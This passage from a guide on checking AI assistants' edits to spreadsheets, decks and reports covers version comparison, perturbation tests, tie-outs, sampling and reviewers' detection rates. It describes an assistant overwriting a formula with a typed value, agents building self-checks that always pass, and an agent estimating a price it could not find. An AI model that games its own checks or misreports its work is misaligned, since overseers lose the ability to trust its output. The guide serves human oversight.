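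A hash quickly identifies the files that nobody touched. If the ledger has the same hash as its frozen copy, it hasn't changed. A different hash doesn't show that any cell changed, because an Excel file is a compressed folder, and saving it again can alter the compressed data even when every cell is the same. Comparing the unpacked text isn't reliable either. Meerkerk (2019), in *Comparing Spreadsheets*, gives the example of a word that appears in one cell. When someone repeats it in other cells, Excel may move the word to a shared list and leave only references on the sheet, so the text stored for the first cell changes even though its value doesn't.

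The reviewer therefore has to compare the contents in stages:

1. Compare the structure of the two workbooks, including hidden sheets, names and links.
2. Line up the rows and columns, then compare the formulas.
3. Recalculate copies of both workbooks and compare the values.
4. Compare the slides, the data behind the charts and the text of the report.
5. Sort every difference into requested, a consequence of the request, or unexplained.

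### Sheets, names and links

The comparison starts with structure because a program has to match the sheets in the two versions before it can compare their contents. Meerkerk's program, CompareXL, pairs sheets by name and then by an internal identifier that stays the same when someone renames a sheet. The reviewer should also list hidden sheets, including those Excel calls "very hidden", which its Unhide command doesn't show.

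Redefining a defined name (a label for a cell, range or calculation) can change a result without changing the formula that uses it. If the growth formula were =B5/Base-1 and someone pointed Base at a cell other than last year's sales, growth would change but the formula's text would not. Hunt (2009), in *An approach for the automated risk assessment of structural differences between spreadsheets*, notes that two workbooks with identical formulas give the same results for the same inputs, provided that nothing else differs, such as names or macros (small programs stored in the workbook).

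Comparison software misses some changes. Of the ten tools Meerkerk tested in 2019, only Microsoft's Spreadsheet Compare reported that someone had hidden a sheet. None reported hidden rows or columns, and none compared charts. The tools may have improved since, which a reviewer can check by hiding a row in a scrap workbook and running the comparison.

CompareXL found 29 of 31 documented changes in a set of corrected Enron spreadsheets. It missed a changed link to another file and reported one changed formula as a changed value. Because it can miss changed links, it's worth checking them separately in Excel's own list of links.

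### Lining up the rows

The simplest comparison, which matches A1 with A1, B1 with B1 and so on, fails as soon as someone inserts a row. Suppose the assistant adds a row below the headings of the sales table, with the note "Unaudited" in A2. Every row below it moves down by one, so the comparison matches North's old 4.20 with an empty cell and South's old 3.10 with North's 4.20. It reports 18 differences, although the assistant filled in only one cell.

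Alignment solves this by finding the longest series of rows that appears in both versions in the same order, even if other rows come between them. Here that series is all seven original rows, from the headings to the growth rate. Only the note is left over, so the program reports it as inserted and then compares each original row with its counterpart.

Matching rows gets harder if the assistant also corrects West, because West's old and new rows are no longer identical. A method that requires exact matches would report that one row was deleted and another added. RowColAlign, the algorithm that Meerkerk adapts, allows a few cells to differ within a matched row, so it can report that 2.70 became 2.07. It aligns columns in the same way.

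*SheetDiff* (Chambers, Erwig and Luckey, 2010), an earlier method, adds or removes one row or column at a time, always picking the step that seems to help most next. A bad early choice can spoil the rest. Meerkerk reports that in the hardest published tests, SheetDiff had error rates of 52% to 96%, while RowColAlign made no errors. Those tests used randomly altered sheets, and the RowColAlign paper didn't consider formulas, so the perfect score may not carry over to business workbooks.

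For a small sheet, a person can align the two versions by hand. *Information and Data Quality in Spreadsheets* (2008) suggests inserting rows until they line up, then filling a third sheet with formulas that test whether each pair of cells is equal. Moved blocks are a problem even with software, because none of the ten tools recognised a move. Those that compared cells reported it as a set of deletions and a set of insertions.

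### Comparing formulas in relative notation

Inserting the note also changes the text of all five formulas. The total moves from B5 to B6, and its formula changes from =SUM(B2:B4) to =SUM(B3:B5), although it still adds the same three regions.

Relative notation, which Excel calls R1C1 (for row and column), describes each reference by its distance from the formula. In this notation the total is =SUM(R[-3]C:R[-1]C), which adds the three cells directly above it. This formula and the other four are the same before and after the insertion, so a comparison in relative notation correctly reports no changed formulas.

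Relative notation can also reveal an error that is hard to see in ordinary notation. Suppose someone adds a fourth region, East, in a new row between West and the total, and the total's range doesn't expand. The formula moves to B6 but is still =SUM(B2:B4), so ordinary notation shows no change. In relative notation it has become =SUM(R[-4]C:R[-2]C), which stops one row short and leaves out East.

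Some of the remaining changes are indirect results of the user's edits. *Excel 2013 Spreadsheet Inquire* (2013) gives an example in which deleting row 9 changes =SUM(E6:E9) to =SUM(E6:E8). Spreadsheet Compare classes this as a "system generated" change and can leave it out of the results. A reviewer should include these changes at least once, because the shorter range is harmless only if row 9 was meant to be deleted. Renaming a sheet also changes the formulas that refer to it, in both notations, which is another reason to compare structure first.

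### Why a comparison of values passes the faulty edit

Six values differ between the frozen copy of the sales workbook and the edited file: West, the total, growth and the three shares. All six are numerically right. To separate the expected changes from the rest, the reviewer can make a second copy of the frozen workbook, type 2.07 in B4 and let Excel recalculate. This produces the workbook the assistant should have returned.

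Comparing the values in that workbook with those in the assistant's version shows no differences, since both have 9.37 in B5. Comparing the formulas shows one difference, in B5, where the expected workbook has =SUM(B2:B4) and the assistant's has a typed 9.37.

A comparison tool has to distinguish a formula replaced by a value from an ordinary changed cell. CompareXL gives this replacement its own category, one of 28 kinds of change it checks for. Hunt describes it as a typical accidental change, made to get around a known error in the source data, and ranks it as high risk.

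The second-copy method works well when the request names a few inputs. If the assistant has restructured the model, the reviewer would have to repeat too much of the job by hand, so going through the full list of differences is quicker. Spreadsheet Compare can export that list to an Excel file, according to Wichita State University's *Excel*, but it can't accept or reject the changes as Word can.

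### Slides, chart data and prose

Workbook tools ignore charts, so the reviewer has to open the data behind each chart and compare both stored copies, the chart's small workbook and its cache, with the old versions.

For slide text, it is enough to extract the words from each slide, including hidden slides and speaker notes, and compare them line by line. Word can compare two saved versions of a report and mark the differences as tracked changes, even if tracking was off during the edit. Footnotes, headers and text boxes belong in the comparison because figures often appear there too.

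### Requested, consequence or unexplained

A difference is requested if the instruction names it. It is a consequence if a formula or the register of figures connects it to a requested change and the new content matches what that connection should produce. Changes that the instruction only allowed, such as a new scale on the chart's axis, can also count as consequences. Any other difference is unexplained until somebody finds a reason for it.

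| Difference after the faulty edit | Before | After | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workbook, West | 2.70 | 2.07 | Requested |
| Workbook, total (value) | 10.00 | 9.37 | Consequence |
| Workbook, total (formula) | =SUM(B2:B4) | None | Unexplained |
| Workbook, growth | 25% | 17.1% | Consequence |
| Workbook, three shares | 42%, 31%, 27% | 44.8%, 33.1%, 22.1% | Consequence |
| Deck, West's bar | 2.70 | 2.07 | Requested |
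| Deck, headline | up 25% | up 17.1% | Consequence |
| Report, growth | 25% | 17.1% | Consequence |
| Report, total | $10.0 million | $9.37 million | Consequence |

The total in B5 needs two rows because its value and its formula belong in different groups. A reviewer who gave each cell a single label would probably mark B5 as a consequence and overlook its formula.

The report's "42%" isn't in the table because it is the same in both versions, so comparing them can't find it. The reviewer has to start from the register, which lists the report as another place where North's share appears. That share changed in C2, but the list of differences shows no change to it in the report.

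On a large job, the group of unexplained changes can be long, and Hunt's risk levels give a rough order for checking them. Besides lost formulas, the high-risk changes include numbers that have become text, and new or deleted sheets. Changed headings are medium risk and sorted ranges are low risk, though it seems the rating for sorting should be higher, given how often sorting led to errors in the Kale experiment.

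### Matching numbers across files

If nobody made a register, the reviewer can rebuild part of it by looking for the same number in different files. The frozen copies are the best place to search because the report and the workbook still agree there. After linking "42%" in the old report to C2 in the old workbook, the reviewer can check whether both have changed.

The reviewer should first convert the source value to the units of the quoted figure, since the growth rate in B7 is stored as 0.17125 and a ledger might record $9.37 million as 9,370,000. The reviewer should then round the converted value to the number of decimal places in the quoted figure, so that 17.125% matches "17.1%". This is more reliable than a fixed tolerance, because a program with a 1% tolerance would treat 2.07 and 2.09 as the same number.

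Unrelated numbers can also match by chance. If a workbook has 1,000 percentages spread evenly between 0 and 100, about ten will round to 42% and only about one to 44.8%. A match on 42% is therefore weak evidence of a link. The label, period and unit have to match too, especially for short, round numbers.

In the sales files, the old total happened to be exactly 10.00, so each region's share had the same digits as its sales. North, for example, had sales of 4.20 and a share of 42%. A program that ignored units and decimal points could link the sentence to North's sales in B2 instead of its share in C2. Because B2 hasn't changed, the program would treat the outdated "42%" as correct.

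Hermans, Sedee and colleagues automated part of this search within spreadsheets. Their algorithm, described in *Data Clone Detection and Visualization*, finds formula results that someone has copied elsewhere as plain text. A match shows a possible link, so someone who knows the figures still has to confirm it.

### The automatic checks in DocOps

For edits that recur every month, a company can write the checks in advance, as Jiang and colleagues did for DocOps. Their programs check a finished file in three ways. Structural checks test how the content is stored, such as whether a cell contains a working formula or a slide contains a real table. Content checks look for required words and figures. Preservation checks confirm that particular parts of the file, such as other sheets or protected styles, have not changed.

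In one spreadsheet task, the program requires two cells to contain formulas, accepts several kinds of formula, and recalculates the expected totals from the workbook. A similar check on the sales files would require B5 to contain a formula that equals the sum of the regions, and the report to contain "44.8%". This check would catch both faults in the edit, but only because someone had listed the report's sentence beforehand.

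To test their checks, Jiang and colleagues had a doctoral student judge 128 results by hand. The checks matched the student's judgment in 122 cases, wrongly accepted three files and wrongly rejected three. In one of the wrongly accepted files, the agent had put the slides in the right order but changed the dimensions of the whole presentation. In one of the wrongly rejected files, the agent had properly removed a blank page, but the check relied on page breaks being stored in a particular way.

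For the second test, the researchers took 36 correct files and planted five faults in each.

| Planted fault | Caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong content | 35 of 36 |
| Damaged structure | 33 of 36 |
| Change to something protected | 34 of 36 |
| Missing file | 36 of 36 |
| Unreadable file | 36 of 36 |

The programs caught 174 of 180 faults, including 72 missing or unreadable files, which are easy to notice. Of the other 108 faults, they caught 102, or 94%. The rate would probably be lower for damage that nobody anticipated, since the researchers both wrote the checks and chose the faults.

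These checks miss changes to anything not on their list, such as the slide dimensions, so they don't replace a full comparison of the files. A search for required words can also pass a false sentence, such as "South brought in 44.8%", which has the right figure but the wrong region. And because the programs read only the stored contents, not the rendered page, a correct headline could run off the edge of a slide and still pass.

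### When no earlier copy exists

The reviewer should first look for a forgotten earlier copy, such as one in the version history, an email attachment or a PDF sent to the board. Old values can also remain inside the files, for example in the workbook embedded in a chart.

A company that doesn't want to keep old copies of confidential workbooks can keep a list of their formulas instead. Hunt's method records each block of matching formulas in relative notation and reduces the typed values to a checksum, a short code similar to a hash. The list would show that B5 used to contain a SUM, without revealing any sales figures.

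Without a record, the reviewer can only look for cells that don't fit their surroundings. *ExceLint* (Barowy, Berger and Zorn, 2018) automates this for formulas. It treats each formula as a set of arrows pointing to the cells it uses, and divides the sheet into rectangles of formulas whose arrows have the same pattern. It flags a formula if changing it to match its neighbours would make the layout more regular, and suggests the neighbours' pattern. It ranks small deviations highest because people easily overlook a formula that misses one row.

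On 70 public workbooks, ExceLint had an average precision of 64.1%, where precision is the share of flagged cells that are really wrong. That average is inflated because the researchers counted the 33 workbooks in which the program flagged nothing as 100%. In the other 37, average precision was about 32%. Across all 70, ExceLint found 89 errors and raised 223 false alarms, so a reviewer would inspect three or four flagged cells for each real error. That is still a good use of time on a large workbook, since the analysis took a median of five seconds.

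ExceLint's average recall, the share of known errors that it found, was 62.1%. Barowy and colleagues acknowledge that the true figure is probably lower, because nobody knows how many errors the workbooks contain. They had also used ExceLint's own coloured display to look for errors.

A flagged formula differs from those around it, but it may be the correct one. In Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet, ExceLint flagged four correct formulas because they differed from the 16 beside them, which mistakenly left out five countries.

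ExceLint wouldn't flag the typed 9.37 in the sales workbook, because it only suggests replacing one formula with another. It also makes no suggestions for a formula that just sums or averages the cells beside it, since such a formula nearly always looks different from its neighbours. An older tool, CUSTODES, seems better suited to finding missing formulas, but it raised 1,816 false alarms for 52 errors in the same workbooks. Some of those alarms may be useful to a reviewer of AI edits, because Barowy and colleagues didn't count a typed number as an error just because it replaced a formula. They found that such numbers rarely made a calculation wrong, and 9.37 doesn't make one wrong either until a regional figure changes.

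A careful reader could still suspect B5, because its label is "Total", its value equals the sum of the three cells above it, and four formulas depend on it. These are good reasons to put a SUM there, but they don't show who typed the number.

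## Testing whether the changed figures are right

Comparing versions shows which figures an assistant changed, but not whether the new ones are right. Agreement between the files doesn't show that either, since all three were consistent with West's wrong 2.70 before the correction. The deck and the report took their numbers from the workbook, so the three files counted as one piece of evidence. *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's evidence standard for auditors of American listed companies, says that more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality.

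A reviewer therefore has to check separately whether the copies agree and whether the original is right. The table lists five tests, roughly ordered by the effort they take, and shows which ones catch the original error in West and the two faults in the assistant's edit.

| Test | West at 2.70 in every file | 9.37 typed over the SUM | "42%" left in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identities | Missed | Missed until a region changes | Missed |
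| Transposition check | Found, if the ledger's total is known | Missed | Missed |
| Perturbation test | Missed | Found | Missed |
| Tie-out | Found | Missed | Found |
| Independent recalculation | Found | Missed | Found |

No single test catches all three faults, but the perturbation test and the tie-out do so between them.

### Identities that must hold

An identity is an equation that holds whatever the sales were. For example, regional sales add up to the total, and their shares add up to 100%. Once someone writes these identities as formulas beside the table, running them after every edit takes no effort.

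A check that shares add up to 100% should allow for rounding. Rounding a share to one decimal place can move it by up to 0.05 points, so three rounded shares can add up to 99.9%, 100.0% or 100.1%. With 20 shares rounded to whole percentages, the total can be off by up to ten points, and an allowance that large could hide a serious error. It is better to test the unrounded values in the workbook and use the allowance only for slides and reports.

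The sales report passes because it quotes only North's share. If it had listed all three regions and the assistant had updated only the other two, the shares would have been 42%, 33.1% and 22.1%, which add up to 97.2%. A complete breakdown lets readers find this kind of error without opening the workbook.

An identity can also hold when the numbers in it are wrong. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, give the example of a cost of $100 a day, which comes to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February. Dividing the yearly $36,500 by 12 gives $3,041.67 for every month. The monthly figures still add up to the yearly total, but each of them is wrong.

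In a test where AI agents built 101 financial workbooks from scratch, some of the agents' own checks were useless. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, set a forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is true of any average. Dozens of workbooks had a summary cell that could show "OK" while some of the checks behind it were broken. In one by Grok 4.6, the cell's formula detected only checks that showed "FAIL" and missed any that showed an error such as #VALUE!. A safer formula would count the passes and show "OK" only if every check had passed. If an assistant wrote the checks, the reviewer should put a wrong number into a copy of the workbook and see whether the summary cell stops showing "OK".

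### The transposition check

Bookkeepers check for swapped digits by testing whether the difference between two figures is divisible by nine, because swapping neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine. Two neighbouring digits *a* and *b* are worth 10*a* + *b* in units of the second digit's place. Swapped, they are worth 10*b* + *a*, so the difference is 9(*a* − *b*). For West, 70 hundredths became 7 hundredths, a difference of 63, or 9 × 7. The gap in OfficeEditBench's California total is also 63, in units of 10,000 megawatt-hours.

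Dividing by nine also helps find the wrong entry. Suppose the reviewer knows only that the ledger's total is 9.37 and the workbook's is 10.00. The gap is 63 hundredths, and 63 / 9 is 7, so the reviewer looks for a workbook entry whose last two digits differ by seven. The larger digit should come first, because the workbook's total is too high. Of the entries 4.20, 3.10 and 2.70, only West's 2.70 fits both conditions.

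If the difference between two figures is a multiple of nine, two digits may have been swapped, but one difference in nine is a multiple of nine by chance. A misplaced decimal point also has this effect. For example, 20.70 − 2.07 is 18.63, which is nine times 2.07. The check works on inputs and sums, because addition passes the difference on unchanged, but not on shares or growth rates. It also misses most typing errors, such as 2.08 for 2.07.

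### The perturbation test

In a perturbation test, the reviewer changes one input in a copy of the workbook and checks which figures change. The register of figures lists the ones that should change. Here the reviewer raises West from 2.07 to 3.07.

| Figure | Before the test | Formulas intact | Faulty edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 9.37 | 10.37 | 9.37 |
| Growth | 17.1% | 29.6% | 17.1% |
| North's share | 44.8% | 40.5% | 44.8% |
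| South's share | 33.1% | 29.9% | 33.1% |
| West's share | 22.1% | 29.6% | 32.8% |

In the faulty workbook, only West's share changes. The other four figures all depend on B5, which should have risen, so the reviewer checks that cell and finds that 9.37 was typed in.

Raising West by 1.00 is convenient because the total should also rise by exactly 1.00. If it rises by 2.00, a formula is counting West twice. The change has to be large enough to show after rounding. The reviewer should change one input at a time, because raising West and lowering South by the same amount would leave the total unchanged even if the SUM formula is intact.

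When reviewers test a workbook by trying out values, they often don't know what the right answer is. Software testers call this the oracle problem, and Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, considers it the most serious obstacle to testing spreadsheets this way. After an edit, however, the frozen workbook supplies known answers. If the reviewer types 2.70 back into a copy of the edited workbook, the total should return to 10.00 and growth to 25%. In the faulty workbook, the total stays at 9.37. Panko recommends this kind of before-and-after test, although he doubts the method in general. The test shows whether the edit broke anything, but not whether the old formulas were right.

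The perturbation test is especially good at finding errors that have no effect yet, such as the wrong range in Claude's four-quarter total in Yen and colleagues' tests. Wu and Wu used a similar check to find the constant in place of WorkBuddy's AVERAGE formula.

A larger change is worth trying too. In the hardest example Poeltl and colleagues describe, only one agent answered all 130 questions correctly, and its workbook broke when they made large changes to key inputs.

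The test can't show that an input is wrong, because the formulas work the same way with 2.70 as with 2.07. It also can't check typed text in the deck and the report, which stays the same whether it is right or not.

### Tying each figure to its source

To tie out the sales report, the reviewer takes "17.1%", looks up GROWTH in the register, and compares the number, unit, period and label with B7. This shows only that the report matches the workbook, so the reviewer also has to compare the regional figures with the ledger, and last year's 8.00 with last year's report. Before the correction, a reviewer who stopped at the workbook would have approved three wrong figures, which were all the figures in the report.

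Auditors treat original documents as more reliable than copies, and evidence they obtain directly as more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. By that standard, the reviewer should open the ledger rather than rely on an extract the assistant pasted into the workbook. The PCAOB also doesn't accept answers from company staff as sufficient evidence by themselves, and the reviewer should give no more weight to an assistant's assurance that the figures match.

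If the ledger is wrong, a tie-out will confirm the wrong number. A customer's payment or signed order would be stronger evidence because it comes from outside the company. For a quarterly sales report, checking those records is probably worthwhile only for the largest entries.

A reviewer who starts from the report can't discover what is missing from it. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on audit sampling, gives the example of a company that shipped goods without recording the sale. To find such cases, auditors start from the shipping documents and look for the matching sales. Similarly, a reviewer can list the regions in the ledger and look for each one in the workbook, which would reveal a new region that nobody had added.

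The reviewer also needs a rule for small differences. Poeltl and colleagues accept a number if it rounds to the correct value at the required precision, and they allow a difference of one in the last decimal place when both numbers are rounded. They never accept thousands in place of millions. The Wu and Wu checker that wrongly rejected Codex's California figure allowed a difference of only one part in 100 million.

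If the reviewer can't find a figure's source, the figure should count as an error until somebody does. The PCAOB has a similar rule for auditors who can't complete a planned test of a company's controls.

### Calculating the figure again

Auditors distinguish recalculation, which checks the arithmetic, from reperformance, which means doing the work again independently. Making Excel recalculate a workbook only repeats its formulas, including any wrong ones. If the growth formula divided the increase by this year's sales, it would give 1.37 / 9.37, or 14.6%, every time. A reviewer who started from the ledger and the definition of growth, without looking at the formula, would get 1.37 / 8.00, or 17.1%, and notice the error.

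This takes a few minutes for the sales report but could take days for a large financial model. A second assistant could do the job, but it can make the same mistake as the first. In the task with 130 questions, one question asked for the cash-flow movement in share capital, which was 26.4 million. Seven agents instead reported the balance, 933.6 million, so comparing any two of their answers would not have revealed the error.

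Misunderstandings of this kind were the main problem for the better agents. Among the 12 based on Claude and GPT models, 85% of the workbooks with wrong answers went wrong because the agent misread the instructions or lacked professional judgment, and 13% because of errors in building or delivering the workbook. The proportions may differ for corrections to existing files, but repeating the arithmetic evidently isn't enough to check a figure. A second assistant should work from the source data and a person's written definition of each figure, without seeing the first assistant's workbook.

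When nobody can rebuild the model, a rough estimate still catches large errors. One agent let the share of customers using a product grow past 100%, which made the estimated market about 50 times too large.

### How many cells to check

Tie-outs and recalculations take time for every figure, so on a large job the reviewer may check only a sample. Suppose an assistant changed 400 cells and eight of them are wrong. The reviewer checks 124 at random and leaves 276 unchecked. The chance that the first wrong cell is among the unchecked ones is 276/400. If it is, the chance for the second is 275/399, and so on. The chance of missing all eight is

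276/400 × 275/399 × ... × 269/393 = 0.0498

The reviewer therefore has a 95% chance of meeting at least one wrong cell. In general, if *d* of *N* cells are wrong and the reviewer checks *n*, the chance of missing them all is

C(*N* − *d*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Biologists use the same mathematics to plan tests for infected animals, such as salamanders in a shipment, as in *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals*.

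| Wrong cells among 400 | Checks for a 95% chance of meeting at least one |
|---|---|
| 20 | 55 |
| 8 | 124 |
| 4 | 211 |
| 2 | 311 |
| 1 | 380 |

If only one of 400 cells is wrong, a random sample of *n* cells has an *n*/400 chance of including it, so a 95% chance of finding it requires checking 380 cells. Checking the other 20 as well adds little work. Sampling is a reasonable way to find out whether a file has many errors, but a poor way to find a single disastrous one.

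These numbers are correct only if the reviewer recognises every error they meet, which real reviewers don't. The reviewer must also pick cells at random from all 400. Damage from AI edits often comes as a few large losses, so checking the first 124 cells, or one convenient sheet, could miss a badly damaged block. With random selection, the calculation holds however the errors cluster.

### What a clean sample shows

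If a sample of *n* figures contains no errors, the upper 95% bound on the error rate is approximately 3/*n*. With an error rate of *p*, the chance of *n* clean checks in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 5% when *p* is approximately 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who haven't yet had a particular complication, provided they have seen more than 30 cases.

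In the audit-sampling standard's example, an auditor who can tolerate a 5% error rate and finds no errors in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. This matches the rule, since 3/60 is 5%. Two or more errors may lead to the opposite conclusion. Even a sample with no errors is only modestly reassuring for a workbook, because a 5% error rate in 400 cells would mean 20 wrong cells.

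The rule treats the checks as independent draws from a very large population, so its upper bound is higher than necessary when the sample covers much of the file. For 124 clean checks, the rule gives 2.4%, or nearly ten of the 400 cells, while the exact calculation gives seven.

If the sample contains an error, correcting that cell isn't enough. The PCAOB tells auditors to project the errors in a sample onto the full set of items. In its example, overstatements of $3,000 in a sample of 50 items out of 1,000 imply about $60,000 in total. Similarly, one wrong cell in a sample of 124 suggests about three among all 400. The auditor also has to consider the cause. If the assistant took one figure from the wrong quarter, the reviewer should check every figure from that source rather than draw a larger random sample.

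Earlier tests can justify a smaller sample. The PCAOB's standard includes a model that multiplies the chances that successive safeguards miss a problem. Suppose the checks during editing would miss the eight wrong cells half the time, and the identities and perturbation tests would miss them 30% of the time. The sample can then miss them one time in three and still keep the overall risk at 5% (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.33), which takes 51 checks instead of 124. But the multiplication works only if the tests fail independently, and a misread instruction can get past all of them.

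To look for figures that the AI should have changed but didn't, such as the report's "42%", the reviewer has to sample from the register's list of places where dependent figures appear, not from the changed cells.

### Ranking figures by the decision that rests on them

When an important decision depends on a figure, the reviewer can calculate how far off each input would have to be to reverse the decision. Suppose the company will open a new warehouse if sales grew by at least 20%. The reported growth of 17.1% rules that out, but total sales of 9.60, only 0.23 more than the corrected total, would have been enough.

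| Input | Now | Value that gives 20% growth | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4.20 | 4.43 | 5.5% |
| South | 3.10 | 3.33 | 7.4% |
| West | 2.07 | 2.30 | 11.1% |
| Last year | 8.00 | 7.81 | 2.4% |

Last year's figure is the most sensitive, although it wouldn't appear in any list of changes because the assistant never touched it. The reviewer should check it first, then the three regions, the total and the growth formula. North's share can wait because no decision depends on it. If two figures are equally sensitive, the reviewer should start with the one behind the decision that is harder to reverse, such as TransAlta's binding bids.

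This ranking is better than starting with the formulas that look most complicated. Panko argues that complicated formulas are more likely to be wrong, but that ordinary ones probably outnumber them by tens to one and so contain more errors in total. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine an item individually when they can't justify any sampling risk, such as when an error in that item alone could exceed the amount they can accept. Reviewers can't project the results for these hand-picked items onto the rest, so if they find the ten most important figures correct, they have learned little about the other 390.

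### When a program can check everything

A program can compare 400 cells with a ledger in seconds, so the usual reason for sampling, the expense of checking everything, no longer applies. AS 1105 lists effective automation as a reason to test every item. The program has to match entries by identifier and period as well as by amount, or it may accept South's figure in North's row. Planting a few errors in a copy of the documents is a quick way to test the program.

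Suppose ten of the 400 changed cells affect the warehouse decision, so a person checks each one. Another 260 are copies of 18 formulas. A person reads the 18 formulas, and a program confirms that the copies match them in relative notation. A program also compares 100 typed inputs with the ledger. The last 30 cells come from signed contracts, which a person can read in an afternoon. These checks cover all 400 cells, so there is no need to sample.

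With 2,000 contracts, sampling would make sense. The reviewer would first read every contract large enough to change the decision, then check 60 of the others at random. If none of the 60 had an error, the reviewer could put the error rate among those smaller contracts below about 5%. The sample would need to be almost the same size for 20,000 contracts.

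## How many errors human and AI reviewers find

Even a reviewer who reads every changed cell will overlook some errors. Panko's 2016 review covers nine experiments in which over 1,000 people inspected spreadsheets. On average, they found 60% of the errors.

Detection rates vary widely around that average, depending on the error. In one experiment that Panko describes, experienced developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 60% of the developers caught even the simplest errors. Half of the errors had detection rates below 40%, three had rates below 10%, and nobody found all 14.

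### Why three reviewers find less than 95%

The usual way to catch more errors is to add reviewers. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors. They then inspected the spreadsheet again in 20 groups of three, and the groups found 83%.

Three reviewers who missed errors independently would have done better. Each misses 37% of the errors, so all three would miss the same 5% (0.37^3), and together they would find 95%.

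The meetings explain little of the gap. No group found an error that all its members had missed, but only one group missed an error that a member had found. Differences in skill between students don't explain the gap either, provided the groups formed at random. The chance that three randomly chosen people all miss a particular error is the cube of the average miss rate for that error, however much their skills differ. The remaining explanation is that some errors are hard for nearly everyone to find.

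Suppose there are eight errors, and one reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each of six of them but only a 12% chance of finding each of the other two.

| Reviewers | Six easier errors | Two harder errors | All eight | If all eight were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 12% | 63% | 63% |
| 3 | 99% | 32% | 82% | 95% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 47% | 87% | 99% |

These rates are invented, but they come close to Panko's result for three reviewers. Two more reviewers find few additional errors because hardly any easy ones are left.

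Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, found the same pattern without any meetings. The 34 accounting and finance students in their experiment worked alone and corrected 58% of 42 planted errors on average. The researchers then pooled the results of every possible group of three, which gave 81%. If the students had missed errors independently of one another, the pooled figure would have been 93%.

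Reviewers should therefore work separately, then combine their lists of errors. After two or three reviewers, a different kind of test, such as the perturbation test, is probably more useful than another reviewer.

### Slips, formulas and omissions

Panko's 2008 paper gives rough detection rates of 85% to 99% for slips such as typing mistakes, 40% to 60% for wrong formulas, and about zero for errors in the overall model, which include omissions.

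Slips aren't always that easy to find. Bishop and McDaid also tested 13 professionals, who corrected 79% of the formula errors but only 68% of the data-entry errors, such as negative values and numbers entered as text. West's 2.70 would be even harder to find, because nothing in the workbook shows that it is wrong.

The register of figures should help reviewers find omissions, since it gives them a list to tick off, but none of these experiments tested such a list.

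Reviewers also sometimes find an error but fix it incorrectly. One formula in Bishop and McDaid's workbook pointed to the wrong cell on another sheet. Of the 13 professionals, five corrected it, and six noticed it but entered another wrong formula. Someone should check a reviewer's repairs as carefully as the assistant's edits.

Professionals corrected 72% of the errors overall, more than students did, and took less time. An earlier experiment cited by Panko found that experience made people faster but no more accurate. The share of cells a person inspects may matter more than experience. In Bishop and McDaid's data, it accounted for 64% of the variation in the number of errors corrected. Motivation may explain some of this, since a keen reviewer will open more cells and think harder about each.

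The students in Panko's 1999 experiment were overconfident when they inspected alone. He later attributed this to reviewers remembering the errors they catch but getting no feedback about the ones they miss. A company can provide that feedback by planting errors in a copy of the workbook. If a reviewer finds six of ten planted errors and also finds nine real ones, the workbook had roughly 9 / 0.6 = 15 real errors, of which six remain. This estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones.

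### Reviewing work that nobody watched

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that letting an assistant work alone moves the checking to other stages, including a review at the end.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each on how well users check an AI agent that browses the web. In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one, and only three of those six users noticed.

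In the second study, people used a summary to judge an agent's finished answers. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when it was text with links to the evidence, and 65% when it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary was used for different tasks, so the ranking is uncertain.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A tidy list of edits could mislead a reviewer of the sales files in the same way. A list of assumptions would be more useful, because it might include one the reviewer can check, such as "last year's 8.00 covers the same quarter".

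These were web searches rather than spreadsheets. No experiment seems to have presented the same errors once as a colleague's work and once as an AI's, so it isn't clear whether the 60% detection rate applies to workbooks an assistant has edited.

### Co-audit tools and their tests

In *Co-audit*, Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "co-audit" for tools that help a person check AI output. They describe a cycle in which the user writes a request, the AI responds and the user audits the response. The user may find that the response is right, that it is wrong, or that they asked for the wrong thing.

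Two spreadsheet tools from Microsoft Research help users find such errors. One translates the program that the AI wrote back into plain steps, such as "Column sales divided by 12", which the user can edit. If the user wanted the average of 12 months and the column holds a single month's sales, the user can see the misunderstanding in that step. The other tool, ColDeco, splits a complicated calculation into helper columns and groups the rows that behave alike. In one example, a formula that builds initials from people's names works in one group of rows and wrongly returns a missing value in the other, so the user knows where to look.

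Gordon and colleagues also list ten principles from a one-day workshop and the discussions after it. The first is to avoid relying on the model alone to check itself. Their example is a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had supplied were real, got the answer yes, filed them and was fined. Other principles are to direct the user's attention to the most likely errors and to involve a second person. The researchers also warn that people may trust a checking tool too much.

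Later tests justify that warning. In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

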